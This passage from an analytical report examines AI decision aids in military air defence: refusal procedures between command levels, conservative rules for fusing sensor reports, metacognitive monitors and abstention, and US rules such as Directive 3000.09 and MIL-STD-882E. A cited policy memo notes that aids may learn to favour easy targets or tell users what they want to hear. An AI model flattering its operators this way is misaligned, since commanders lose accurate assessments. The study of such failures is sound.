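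Monitoring could begin by counting how often local commanders refuse the aid's recommendations. If they declined 10 of 200 in exercises and then 30 of 200 on deployment, the engineers would have a reason to investigate. Comparing these counts would not help them detect an aid that had been wrong in the same way since its first day, because its output would not change.

The team did not test any of the remedies, and its schedule for them is inconsistent. In the detailed assessment, the earliest design phase includes making the strategic aid able to handle refusals, but in the summary table this work comes in later phases. The team also recommends a further study of where to put AI in the command structure.

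### A procedure for declining a recommendation

The airfield example can show what a usable procedure would contain. Suppose the fighters must turn within three minutes to catch the cruise missiles, or within four to catch the bombers. An order takes 30 seconds to reach the pilots.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The strategic aid sends a numbered recommendation with the target, the forces it wants and the latest useful time for a reply | Illustration |
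| Object | The local level sends that number, its own proposal, its reason, and the age and source of its data | Cruz and colleagues call for live exchange; the contents are illustration |
| Replan | The strategic aid confirms receipt, stops counting the fighters as assigned and looks for others | The study calls for an aid that can process a refusal; the method is illustration |
| Decide | The commander above both levels chooses | US doctrine lets the area commander hold or delegate engagement authority; its use here is illustration |
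| Time limit | The commander answers before the first option expires | The study calls for time standards, and for timeouts in its missile scenario; the numbers are illustration |
| Default | Without an answer, the local commander follows a rule agreed beforehand | Illustration, apart from the right of self-defence in US doctrine |

How the objection could be resolved depends on the reason for it. If the local level objects because half of Patriot's launchers have failed, the strategic aid can add that fact and recalculate. If the fighters are short of fuel, the aid has to find other aircraft. If the two levels value the airfield differently, more data will not help and the commander has to choose.

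If the local level takes 20 seconds to object, the commander has 2 minutes and 10 seconds before it is too late to send the fighters after the missiles. After that, the fighters can still reach the bombers for one more minute, so a commander who hesitates has in effect accepted the strategic aid's recommendation.

The default should therefore come from the commander's priorities. Suppose the commander has said that a hit on the airfield is five times as bad as a hit elsewhere. By the earlier arithmetic, the fighters should attack the bombers as long as Patriot works, because attacking the missiles would be justified only if a hit on the airfield were more than 12 times as bad. If Patriot fails, the threshold drops to three, so the fighters should attack the missiles. The local commander knows best whether Patriot is working and can apply this rule without a link to headquarters.

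If a link broke, headquarters could still wrongly believe that the fighters had gone after the bombers. The strategic aid could prevent this by counting forces as assigned only after receiving an acceptance. A lost refusal would then no longer leave the bombers unopposed, though headquarters might send a second pair of fighters unnecessarily if an acceptance failed to arrive.

Nobody has tested this procedure. It would be too slow against a sea-skimming missile and would not help when both levels agree on a mistake, as in the F/A-18 shoot-down of 2003.

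### Combining reports without counting them twice

The most direct protection against double counting is a label on each report that shows which sensor made the observation, when, and with what software. If one observation reaches headquarters by three routes, staff can tell from the label that all three reports describe the same observation. The software record would also let staff see that two batteries might share an error, though not how often they do. Labels fail when an older data link has no room for them, or when somebody retypes a report and leaves the label out.

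Without reliable labels, staff can use a rule that is safe even if the reports are copies. For two probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ that a track is a missile, the weighted geometric mean is

*p* ∝ *p*₁ʷ × *p*₂¹⁻ʷ

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the first report counts. (It is unrelated to the value of the airfield.) The symbol ∝ means that the result still needs scaling so that the probabilities of "missile" and "not a missile" add up to 1. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) calls this log-linear pooling. With odds the scaling is unnecessary:

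combined odds = (first odds)ʷ × (second odds)¹⁻ʷ

In the earlier example, one battery's report gave odds of 30 to 49, or 38 per cent, and counting it twice gave 95. With the new rule, two copies give

(30 ÷ 49)ʷ × (30 ÷ 49)¹⁻ʷ = 30 ÷ 49

The probability stays at 38 per cent whatever the weight. Both reports already take into account that missiles are rare. Because the weights add up to 1, the rule also counts that rarity only once.

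The rule is too cautious when the reports are independent. Reports from two independent radars with this accuracy would justify a 95 per cent probability that the track is a missile, but the rule still gives 38 per cent. A commander who fires only above 50 per cent would hold fire, even though 95 of every 100 such tracks would be missiles. When the second battery shared half of the first one's false alarms, the correct figure was 52 per cent, so the rule is too cautious in that case as well.

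*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes the same point with samples. If two sources each report 15 successes in 20 trials, multiplying their distributions gives the result for 30 in 40, which is right only if no trial appears in both samples. The geometric mean gives the result for 15 in 20. It is also exactly right for some overconfident sources. Suppose two sources with independent evidence each report odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence each has justifies only 4 to 1. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which the geometric mean also gives.

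The weight given to each source can matter as much as the rule for combining them. On a night like that of the Gettysburg shoot-down, a cruiser with faulty IFF might give a contact an 85 per cent chance of being a missile, while a carrier that receives the contact's friendly reply gives 1 per cent. Equal weights produce a combined estimate of 19 per cent. If the staff trust the cruiser more and give it a weight of 0.8, the estimate rises to 61 per cent, enough to justify firing. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) gives an example in which always using the better-informed source does better than averaging the two. To set sensible weights, staff therefore need to know the condition of each unit's equipment.

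The order in which command levels combine reports also affects the result. If a battalion averages two reports equally and a theatre headquarters then averages the result equally with a third, the third report has half the total weight and the others a quarter each. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) describes a related rule for dependent opinions that behaves the same way. Combining two identical opinions leaves them unchanged, but the result for three different opinions depends on which two are combined first.

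### Combining positions

A similar rule, covariance intersection, combines estimates of an aircraft's position. Each radar reports a position and a covariance matrix, a table of numbers that describes how large its errors are in each direction and how they are related. If the matrices are Σ₁ and Σ₂, the combined matrix Σ satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = *w*Σ₁⁻¹ + (1 − *w*)Σ₂⁻¹

The inverse of a covariance matrix measures how much information an estimate contains, so the rule takes a weighted average of the information instead of adding it. The combined position uses the same weights. Engineers usually choose *w* to minimise the remaining uncertainty.

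Suppose one radar locates an aircraft to within 10 metres from east to west and 100 metres from north to south, and a second radar, viewing it from another side, does the reverse. If their errors are independent, the combined error is about 10 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection gives about 14 metres, which is less precise but still far better than either radar's 100 metres in its weaker direction. If both reports came from the first radar, covariance intersection would keep that radar's original error, whereas assuming independence would wrongly reduce the 100-metre error to 71 metres.

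*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the rule never understates the uncertainty, whatever the correlation between the estimates, provided that no radar understates its own errors. The main objection, from *State Estimation* (2026), is that the rule treats all data as fully correlated and cannot exploit independent information. But Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independence routinely fails when several machines observe the same world.

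The evidence for both conservative rules comes from proofs and worked examples, not from trials in an air defence headquarters. Neither rule corrects a mistake that both aids make. For example, if two identical aids each give a friendly jet a 95 per cent chance of being a missile, the geometric mean is also 95 per cent. Both rules also require staff to know that the two reports describe the same aircraft.

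A single percentage can also hide why a track is uncertain, since 50 per cent could come from strong evidence on both sides or from no evidence at all. *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025) proposes a cockpit display that shows belief, disbelief and ignorance separately, along with any conflict between sensors. In one mock-up, the combined evidence points to an enemy although one sensor suggests a neutral aircraft, and the pilot can decide which sensor to trust or look for more information. If a cruiser's IFF were faulty, such a display could show ignorance instead of suspicion. The paper reports no test of the design with pilots.

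### Johnson's safety programme

Johnson and colleagues, whose wider programme included the hazard study, sort the failures of AI decision aids into poor recommendations, problems between people and machines, and attacks on the system. They list root causes separately because one failure can have several. A wrong identification might come from mislabelled training data or from bad sensor data during use.

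The taxonomy is a useful checklist for investigating a single aid. It fits failures between command levels less well because it has no entry for two aids that are each sound but disagree, or for a headquarters that counts one report twice.

The programme proposes four kinds of remedy. "Inherently safe design" includes removing inputs that do not cause the outcome, such as the background in a radar image. "Safety reserves" means checking the training data and allowing more time for training. In other fields of engineering, a reserve is a margin beyond what a structure needs, so the equivalent for an aid might be a rule that requires 95 per cent confidence where 90 would be enough. "Safe fail" covers manual overrides and alerts to the operator when the aid may be wrong. "Procedural safeguards" are measures during use, such as audits, training and posted warnings. *Determining Safety Risks for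 Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) presented the same four categories to military safety engineers, which shows that the scheme has spread but does not test whether it works.

The most ambitious remedy is metacognition, in which software checks the aid's competence. In Johnson's design, a monitoring process keeps a model of the situation and a memory of the aid's past performance, and compares them with the aid's recommendations. She lists 14 capabilities, including estimating uncertainty, recognising an unfamiliar situation, predicting poor performance and detecting failed components. Detecting failed components might have warned the new watch on Gettysburg that IFF was unreliable.

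Johnson proposes a broad architecture but reports no test of a complete monitor. A monitor can also share the aid's blind spots. If engineers train both on the same harmless drone swarms, the memory will contain only successes when a hostile swarm arrives.

A more recent proposal could make that problem worse. Walker, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Metacognition for Safe and Responsible AI*, add a number they call "mood", which rises after successes and falls after failures or when the environment is uncertain. A higher mood raises the system's confidence and its willingness to take risks. They prove that the resulting adjustment always lies between 0 and 1, but this follows from the formula they chose and does not show that the confidence is accurate. After a hundred harmless swarms, such an aid might be at its most confident just before the attack. Johnson, Karimi and Bengio,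 in *Imagining and building wise machines*, suggest benchmarks for metacognition, which would at least let engineers compare such designs. (This is a different Johnson.)

Under the "safe fail" principle, an aid whose metacognition warns of uncertainty should return control to a person. But Johnson and colleagues also argue that very short deadlines may require more automation. During a mass attack, the aid may be uncertain when the crew has no time to take over, so a commander has to decide in advance which principle to follow.

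### When an aid should not answer

Three narrower techniques could provide parts of such a monitor: calibrated confidence, abstention, and detection of unfamiliar inputs.

An aid is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Engineers can check this by collecting the tracks it rated about 95 per cent likely to be hostile and counting how many were. To estimate the true share to within two percentage points, they would need about 460 such tracks, which few ships will ever record outside a simulator. The result is also valid only for the region where they ran the check. Even a perfectly calibrated aid can be useless. If 2 per cent of a region's tracks are hostile, an aid could achieve perfect calibration by giving every track a probability of 2 per cent, which would not help operators tell hostile tracks from the rest.

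An aid that can abstain gives no classification when its confidence is too low. Suppose it makes 50 errors on 1,000 tracks, and 40 of them are among the 100 tracks with the lowest confidence. If it abstains on those 100, its error rate on the tracks it classifies falls from 5 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The crew then has to identify the 100 difficult tracks, with 36 seconds for each if they are spread over an hour but only six if they arrive in a ten-minute attack. Passing them to a higher command level helps only if the staff there have time and other evidence. Each of these tracks should also show that the aid abstained.

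If the destroyer's aid was confident that drone swarms were harmless, detecting unfamiliar inputs might have saved the ship from the swarm, but abstention would not have. This kind of detection measures how far a new track lies from the training examples, regardless of the classifier's confidence. If every swarm in the training data had 30 to 80 drones, the system could flag a swarm of six. It would miss an attack by 40 ordinary drones because they would look like the harmless swarms.

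The method also produces false warnings. If engineers set the threshold so that 1 per cent of familiar tracks exceed it, a ship that detects 500 tracks a day will get about five false warnings. A lower threshold would catch more unusual attacks but also give the crew more reason to ignore the warnings.

Shaya's 2026 experiments show why such warnings are needed, but they measured classification and did not test whether a detector could have flagged the unfamiliar images. A navy therefore cannot conclude from them that an aid will abstain at the right moment.

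### Checking whether a person can really intervene

Even a well-designed warning helps only if someone can act on it. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) adapts a method for finding where people and software can support each other. Nagy and Miller wrote the paper for the Navy office that certifies weapons as safe. The office's rules require engineers to inspect the code of critical functions, which is impractical for a learned model. If a person can supervise the function, the office can treat it as less critical.

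The analysts divide a mission into tasks and list the abilities each one requires. They rate each person or machine by colour: green for able, yellow for less than fully reliable, orange for partly able and red for unable. They also ask whether people can see what the software is doing, predict what it will do and redirect it. The result shows which tasks have a second way to succeed and which depend on a single person or machine.

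Nagy and Miller work through an invented example of two robots that deliver packages. A person can check on a screen that a robot has recognised the right customer, which reduces the software's autonomy. They concede that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, where the evaluators may have to accept the risk. They also write that the method does not fully solve the problem of evaluating learned components.

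The paper contains no weapon trial, but analysts could use its method to find a weakness in air defence if they rated each command level separately. For the task "check whether the aircraft is climbing", the crew of Vincennes would be rated yellow, because they had the data but displayed it poorly. Rear Admiral Less would be rated red, so his approval would not count as a second check, although an organisation chart would show it as one.

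The main danger is that an approval button could lower a function's official criticality without making it safer, since people approved some of Patriot's mistaken engagements in 2003. Nagy and Miller recognise part of this problem when they write that final approval is meaningless if the user doesn't know enough to judge the software's output. The colour ratings are also subjective, so an office could test them by having two teams rate the same system independently and comparing the results.

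Nagy and Miller disagree with the hazard study's call for monthly updates. They advise against updating training data on deployed platforms until the Navy has a better process, and want safety evaluators to re-examine any change. They describe a ship whose poor connection repeatedly interrupts a download, leaving the crew with a corrupted file that looks complete. An old model may miss a new tactic, but a hurried update could spread an error across the fleet. A navy could reduce both risks by testing each update ashore and keeping the previous version on board.

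### Predicting the result of an engagement

Another kind of aid would show a commander the likely results of each choice. *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Johnson, 2021) describes a concept for real-time wargaming, in which software explores possible actions, their effects and the enemy's responses. At the airfield, it could show both command levels that attacking the missiles leaves six others free to reach undefended sites. Both levels would then be working from the same forecast, though they might still disagree.

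Jones and colleagues designed an aid with a similar purpose in 2020, but their simulation mainly measured whether an engagement could finish in time. They divided it into 17 decision points and tried three single threats:

| Threat | Time available | Decisions made by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stress | 58.65 minutes | People | Every engagement finished in time |
| Moderate stress | 9.72 minutes | A mixture of people and AI | 8.08 minutes on average over 1,000 runs |
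| High stress | 1.51 minutes | AI alone | Success only if AI saved more than 97 per cent of the time |

The high-stress case allowed just over five seconds for each decision. The team estimated the time saved at each level of automation from a curve it had drawn up itself, so the simulation shows how fast an aid would have to be but does not establish how fast a real one is or whether it would predict consequences correctly. The team left simultaneous attacks to future work, although these are the cases in which firing at one threat may leave too few interceptors for another.

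Johnson reports that Edwards tested predictions in simulations of a ship's laser against drone swarms. Edwards trained three common types of model to forecast whether the ship would win.

| Model | Correct when the ship fired at the closest drone first (35 runs) | Correct when it fired at the armed drone first (34 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification tree | 77% | 97% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 83% | 94% |
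| Logistic regression | 86% | 79% |

The ship won 89 per cent of all the simulations in which it fired at the armed drone first, so always predicting a win would have been right about that often. Logistic regression did worse than this baseline. The tree did better, but it beat the random forest by only one run out of 34. The kind of error also matters, because a captain who wrongly expects to win may not ask for help. Across both sets of runs, logistic regression wrongly predicted a win five times and the tree did so once.

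The models predicted fights in the same simulator that produced their training data, so the results do not show how well they would predict fights against an enemy who behaved differently from the simulated one. They predicted only whether one ship would win. To advise several command levels, an aid would have to forecast what the other levels would lose from each choice, which depends on what the enemy does next.

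## Rules and organisational measures for decision aids

Engineers and commanders can adopt such safeguards voluntarily, but US policy requires much more of software inside a weapon than of software that advises the person who fires it. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

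The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank targets, and determine when to fire, as long as the operator controls which targets are selected.

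Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but it does require the services to test these weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and to watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. Displays must show the system's status in a form that trained operators can readily understand.

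Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. They need a new review if the algorithms, mission or operating environment later change beyond what the earlier approval covers. This could prevent a scope mismatch, but the exemptions are broad. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. No weapon was known to have gone through the review, according to a 2019 congressional report cited in Human Rights Watch (2023).

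### Three aids under the directive

| Aid | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier built into a Patriot-type battery | Yes | Not for defending a staffed base against sudden or mass attack |
| Software that only ranks tracks | Yes, if it is part of a weapon system; otherwise no | No, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode outside the exemptions |
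| Theatre planning aid | No, if it is separate from any weapon | No |

Suppose engineers replace the fixed missile criteria in a Patriot-type battery with a learned classifier. The battery counts as autonomous because it has an automatic mode, even if its crew normally confirms each shot. It is exempt from approval by the three officials because its purpose is to stop missiles, although its worst error would be to hit a friendly aircraft. If the Army moved the battery from a desert to the outskirts of a busy airport, it would still have to consider whether the classifier needed more testing, but it would not need the officials' approval. Testing also helps only if somebody acts on the results. Before the 2003 shoot-downs, operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks.

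It is harder to tell whether the directive covers software that ranks tracks. It does when the software runs inside the battery's own system, because the directive lists identifying and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the battalion runs the same code on a separate computer and sends the ranking to the battery, the exclusion for "systems that are not weapon systems" may apply. The crew could then receive a ranking that carries more authority than their own aid's but comes from less-tested software. Networks such as IBCS, which connect separate radars and launchers, make it harder to say where the weapon system ends.

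The directive does not cover theatre planning aids like those in the DASH experiments, but it does cover a commander's order to use a covered weapon, even when such an aid produced the options. Anyone who authorises or directs the use of a covered weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update could change any of the 2023 rules, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

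The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing national security AI, and exchanges for agencies to share data and models. Sharing data could fill regional gaps like the one in the destroyer's training set, but sharing models would make it more likely that a battery and its headquarters run the same software and make the same mistake.

Other changes favour speed. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If air defence adopted this arrangement, a superior's silence would count as consent, as it did on the night of the Gettysburg shoot-down.

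In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must weigh the risk of delay and reuse approvals from other services that face the same threat. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The rule saves time when two bases are alike. For a learned aid, a new region or command level can be a material change even if the code is identical, so reviewers would have to treat it as one. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

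### Should the directive cover decision aids?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that the directive leaves a gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that a decision aid narrows the choices before a person sees them, but that policymakers have neglected these aids because they assume that a person who approves a recommendation has exercised judgement. They also say the danger is growing as these aids begin to use general-purpose AI models, and cite reports that the Maven Smart System now includes Anthropic's Claude.

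Some of the failures the memo lists could easily cross command levels. An aid might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones, or to tell its users what they want to hear. A theatre aid that has learned to agree with its staff would pass the staff's own assumptions to a battery as a machine's assessment. The memo bases its account of technical failures on experiments with AI models, not on investigations of military accidents.

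Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose four remedies:

- **Accountability.** The updated directive would name one person as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would review every such target at each stage, and the aid would keep readable records of its reasoning.
- **Research.** The Pentagon would pay for more testing, including realistic simulations under time pressure.
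- **Purchasing standards.** Aids would have to resist manipulation and follow their commanders' intent.
- **Training.** Operators, commanders and technical staff would learn how the aids fail.

Naming one accountable person could have helped in the 2003 F/A-18 case, where staff at two batteries and a coordination centre each became more confident because of the others. It would have done little to help Rear Admiral Less in 1988, who had authority but no independent evidence. Reviewing every target at each stage could catch a wrong label before it spread, but at 20 seconds per track, checking 30 tracks would take an officer at each level 10 minutes. The memo's example is an attack on a ground target, where staff usually have more time.

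Defenders of the current rules could reply that existing duties cover decision aids. The law of war binds every commander, whatever software is in use. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for well-defined uses and testing within them. The directive covers ranking and identification software inside a weapon, so the gap is narrower than the memo suggests.

The reply is weaker for aids outside a weapon, where the duties are more general and the Pentagon applies them unevenly. GAO, the congressional audit office, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously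 after deployment. The guidelines come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to show how common these problems are.

### Hazard ratings under MIL-STD-882E

Directive 3000.09 already applies MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, to weapons. The standard requires engineers to identify hazards, rate the risk of each, reduce it and check that the reduction worked. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and more serious risks require a more senior official. The standard ranks removing a hazard by design above adding a warning, and a warning above relying on procedures or training.

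A risk rating combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For an accident that could kill, the standard's matrix gives a "high" risk if the probability over a system's life is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a "serious" risk if it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. (The standard offers these numerical ranges as examples.)

An aid's risk rating can change when it moves to a new site, even if its software stays the same. Suppose a battery has a one in a million chance of shooting down each friendly aircraft it observes. If it observes 500 in its service life, the probability of a shoot-down is about 1 in 2,000, a serious risk. Near a busy airport it might observe 5,000, which raises the probability to about 1 in 200, a high risk. A learned classifier could also make more errors on unfamiliar traffic. At ten errors per million aircraft, even the battery that observes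 only 500 would be a high risk.

Because software does not wear out like a mechanical part, the standard rates it by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software with more control needs more thorough analysis and testing, including code inspections, which are impractical for learned models. An aid that only advises a person counts as having less control, even if the person cannot check its advice.

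Rating risk separately at each command level can hide a shared risk. Suppose a battery's aid mislabels 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft as missiles, and its analysts record a risk of 1 in 100,000 because they assume that headquarters will catch nine out of ten of these errors. If headquarters sees only the battery's label, it catches none, and the risk is still 1 in 10,000. The headquarters' analysts may also rely on the battery to catch their own aid's errors. A single team that rated both levels together could find this mistake. The team would do the rating before deployment, and engineers would have to repeat the relevant parts after retraining either aid.

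The standard covers death, injury, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. Kapusta and colleagues replace this list with a broader definition of "harm" that includes harm to the mission. Under it, a wasted interceptor counts as a harm, which makes it easier to include disagreements between two sound aids.

### An assurance case or a certificate

Under their 2025 framework, developers would build an argument, supported by evidence, that an aid will do its job without unacceptable risk. In the first phase, they describe the aid and its intended use, then divide the overall claim into smaller ones. For the airfield, one claim might be that the strategic aid stops counting the fighters as assigned within five seconds of a refusal. In the second phase, developers test each claim and fix what fails until the responsible people accept the argument. In the third phase, which lasts as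 long as the aid is in use, developers monitor the aid and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

This proposal fits scope mismatch best, because the acceptance holds only while the aid stays within its stated scope. If a theatre staff lent its aid to a battery, the evidence would no longer apply. The framework could also save time by reusing test results that safety, security and legal offices now collect separately. However, Kapusta and colleagues set no minimum performance level and assign no roles in the framework, and they acknowledge that it needs more detail for practical use. Developers could follow every step and still omit the claims about other command levels.

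In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its training data and known gaps, the conditions in which it works, its known failures, and the uses for which it is unsuitable. ARI cites Maven, whose image recognition had been trained mainly on data collected in Afghanistan. When US staff used it to follow refugees in Ukraine, it worked poorly until they added local satellite images.

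A battery could learn from a card that an aid's data came from theatre headquarters, but the card could not show how the aid would interact with another one, because the supplier may have no access to the network, the crews or the other aid before the contract. Certification would delay purchase, and ARI does not estimate by how much. Retraining would also make a certificate outdated, so the buyer would still need something like the framework's third phase.

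ARI also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to consider an autonomous lethal engagement. The rule would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which could include much of air defence. The evidence for five seconds is also weak. ARI relies partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and it argues elsewhere that an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation. The crew of Vincennes fired at an airliner despite having several minutes to decide.

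### Legal review and European rules

The directive requires lawyers to review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon before the Pentagon buys or modifies it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want lawyers to review decision aids too, as a "means or method of warfare". The phrase comes from Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Most NATO members are parties, but the United States is not. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends a target counts as a means or method of warfare.

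A legal review could stop a scope mismatch if the lawyers asked where the aid would work and who would use it. An aid that cannot tell airliners from fighters might be lawful over an empty ocean but unsuitable near an airport. Reviewers would be less likely to notice double counting, which depends on how headquarters combines reports. Hegseth's counter-drone memo sets a target of 10 days for legal reviews once lawyers have the necessary information. That may be enough for a familiar weapon, but for a learned aid, developers would first have to produce evidence about its errors in each region.

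NATO's 2021 principles for AI apply to decision aids as well as weapons. They call for lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, human control and efforts to reduce bias. The traceability principle would support labelling reports with their source, but the principles set no test that an aid must pass. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its duties for high-risk AI do not apply to a purely military aid.

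Diplomats have struggled to agree on a worldwide rule. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US and Russian delegations had draft UN rules on autonomous weapons changed to remove a requirement that humans check AI-selected targets.

### Who decides, who checks and who reports

Commanders can change how the levels work together without waiting for a new directive. The times in this table are rough estimates for illustration.

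| Measure | Error it could stop | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| A battery needs a second source before a "missile" label gives it engagement authority | An isolated crew fires on a misclassified aircraft | 30 seconds for a call, a third of the time available against a sea-skimming missile |
| Any level with a friendly identification may order a hold | One unit fires at an aircraft that another shows as friendly | 20 seconds to resolve, in which a missile at 300 metres per second travels 6 kilometres |
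| An approving officer states what independent evidence supports the approval | A crew mistakes approval for confirmation | Seconds if the evidence is on screen, a minute or more if it takes a call |
| All levels train together, with wrong labels and broken links | Units misunderstand one another's plans and limits | Days before deployment |
| Units report faulty identification equipment to everyone who receives their tracks | Headquarters treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy | Up to a minute per fault |

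Rules about authority can fail if people do not know how the equipment will respond. After the Tornado shoot-down, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate step. In ARI's account, which draws on later work by Hawley, the officer directing the batteries before the F/A-18 shoot-down ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. Central Command's summary instead describes an order to launch. If ARI's account is right, the safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or had forgotten, that making the launchers ready would allow the system to fire.

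Giving more people the power to stop an engagement also raises the risk of delaying the response to a real missile. If five officers can each order a hold, and each does so wrongly for 2 per cent of real missiles, independent mistakes would delay the response to 9.6 per cent of them (1 − 0.98⁵). A commander could limit these delays by requiring anyone who orders a hold to cite a specific observation, such as a valid IFF reply, and by preserving the crew's right to fire in self-defence.

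An approving officer could say in a few words whether the approval rests on independent data. Less could have answered "approved, no independent data", which would have told the captain of Vincennes that nobody in Bahrain had checked the aircraft's altitude. The officer could also decline to approve without new evidence when there was time to look for it. About three minutes passed between Less's approval and the launch, which was enough time to ask another ship at least one question.

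Training several command levels together is already partly required, since the directive makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for policy on training units and staffs to use these weapons. Trump's memorandum also orders a wider AI curriculum. A course can teach an officer how an aid fails, but a strike group needs to practise together to find out that its cruiser and carrier have different pictures of the same aircraft. Gettysburg's strike group lost most of its planned exercise.

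The directive's rule on showing a system's status serves the weapon's operator. It does not explicitly require anyone to report that status to the headquarters that receives the operator's tracks. One account said Gettysburg's IFF had 11 faults a day. At that rate, a cruiser would have to send 22 messages a day to report each failure and each repair. An automatic status label on every track would take less of the crew's time.

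Commanders could suspend the second-source rule during a mass attack, as US doctrine already lets them accept weaker identification. They would also have to decide when to restore it. In 2003 the Army kept Patriot on procedures suited to heavy missile attacks throughout a campaign in which real missiles were rare.
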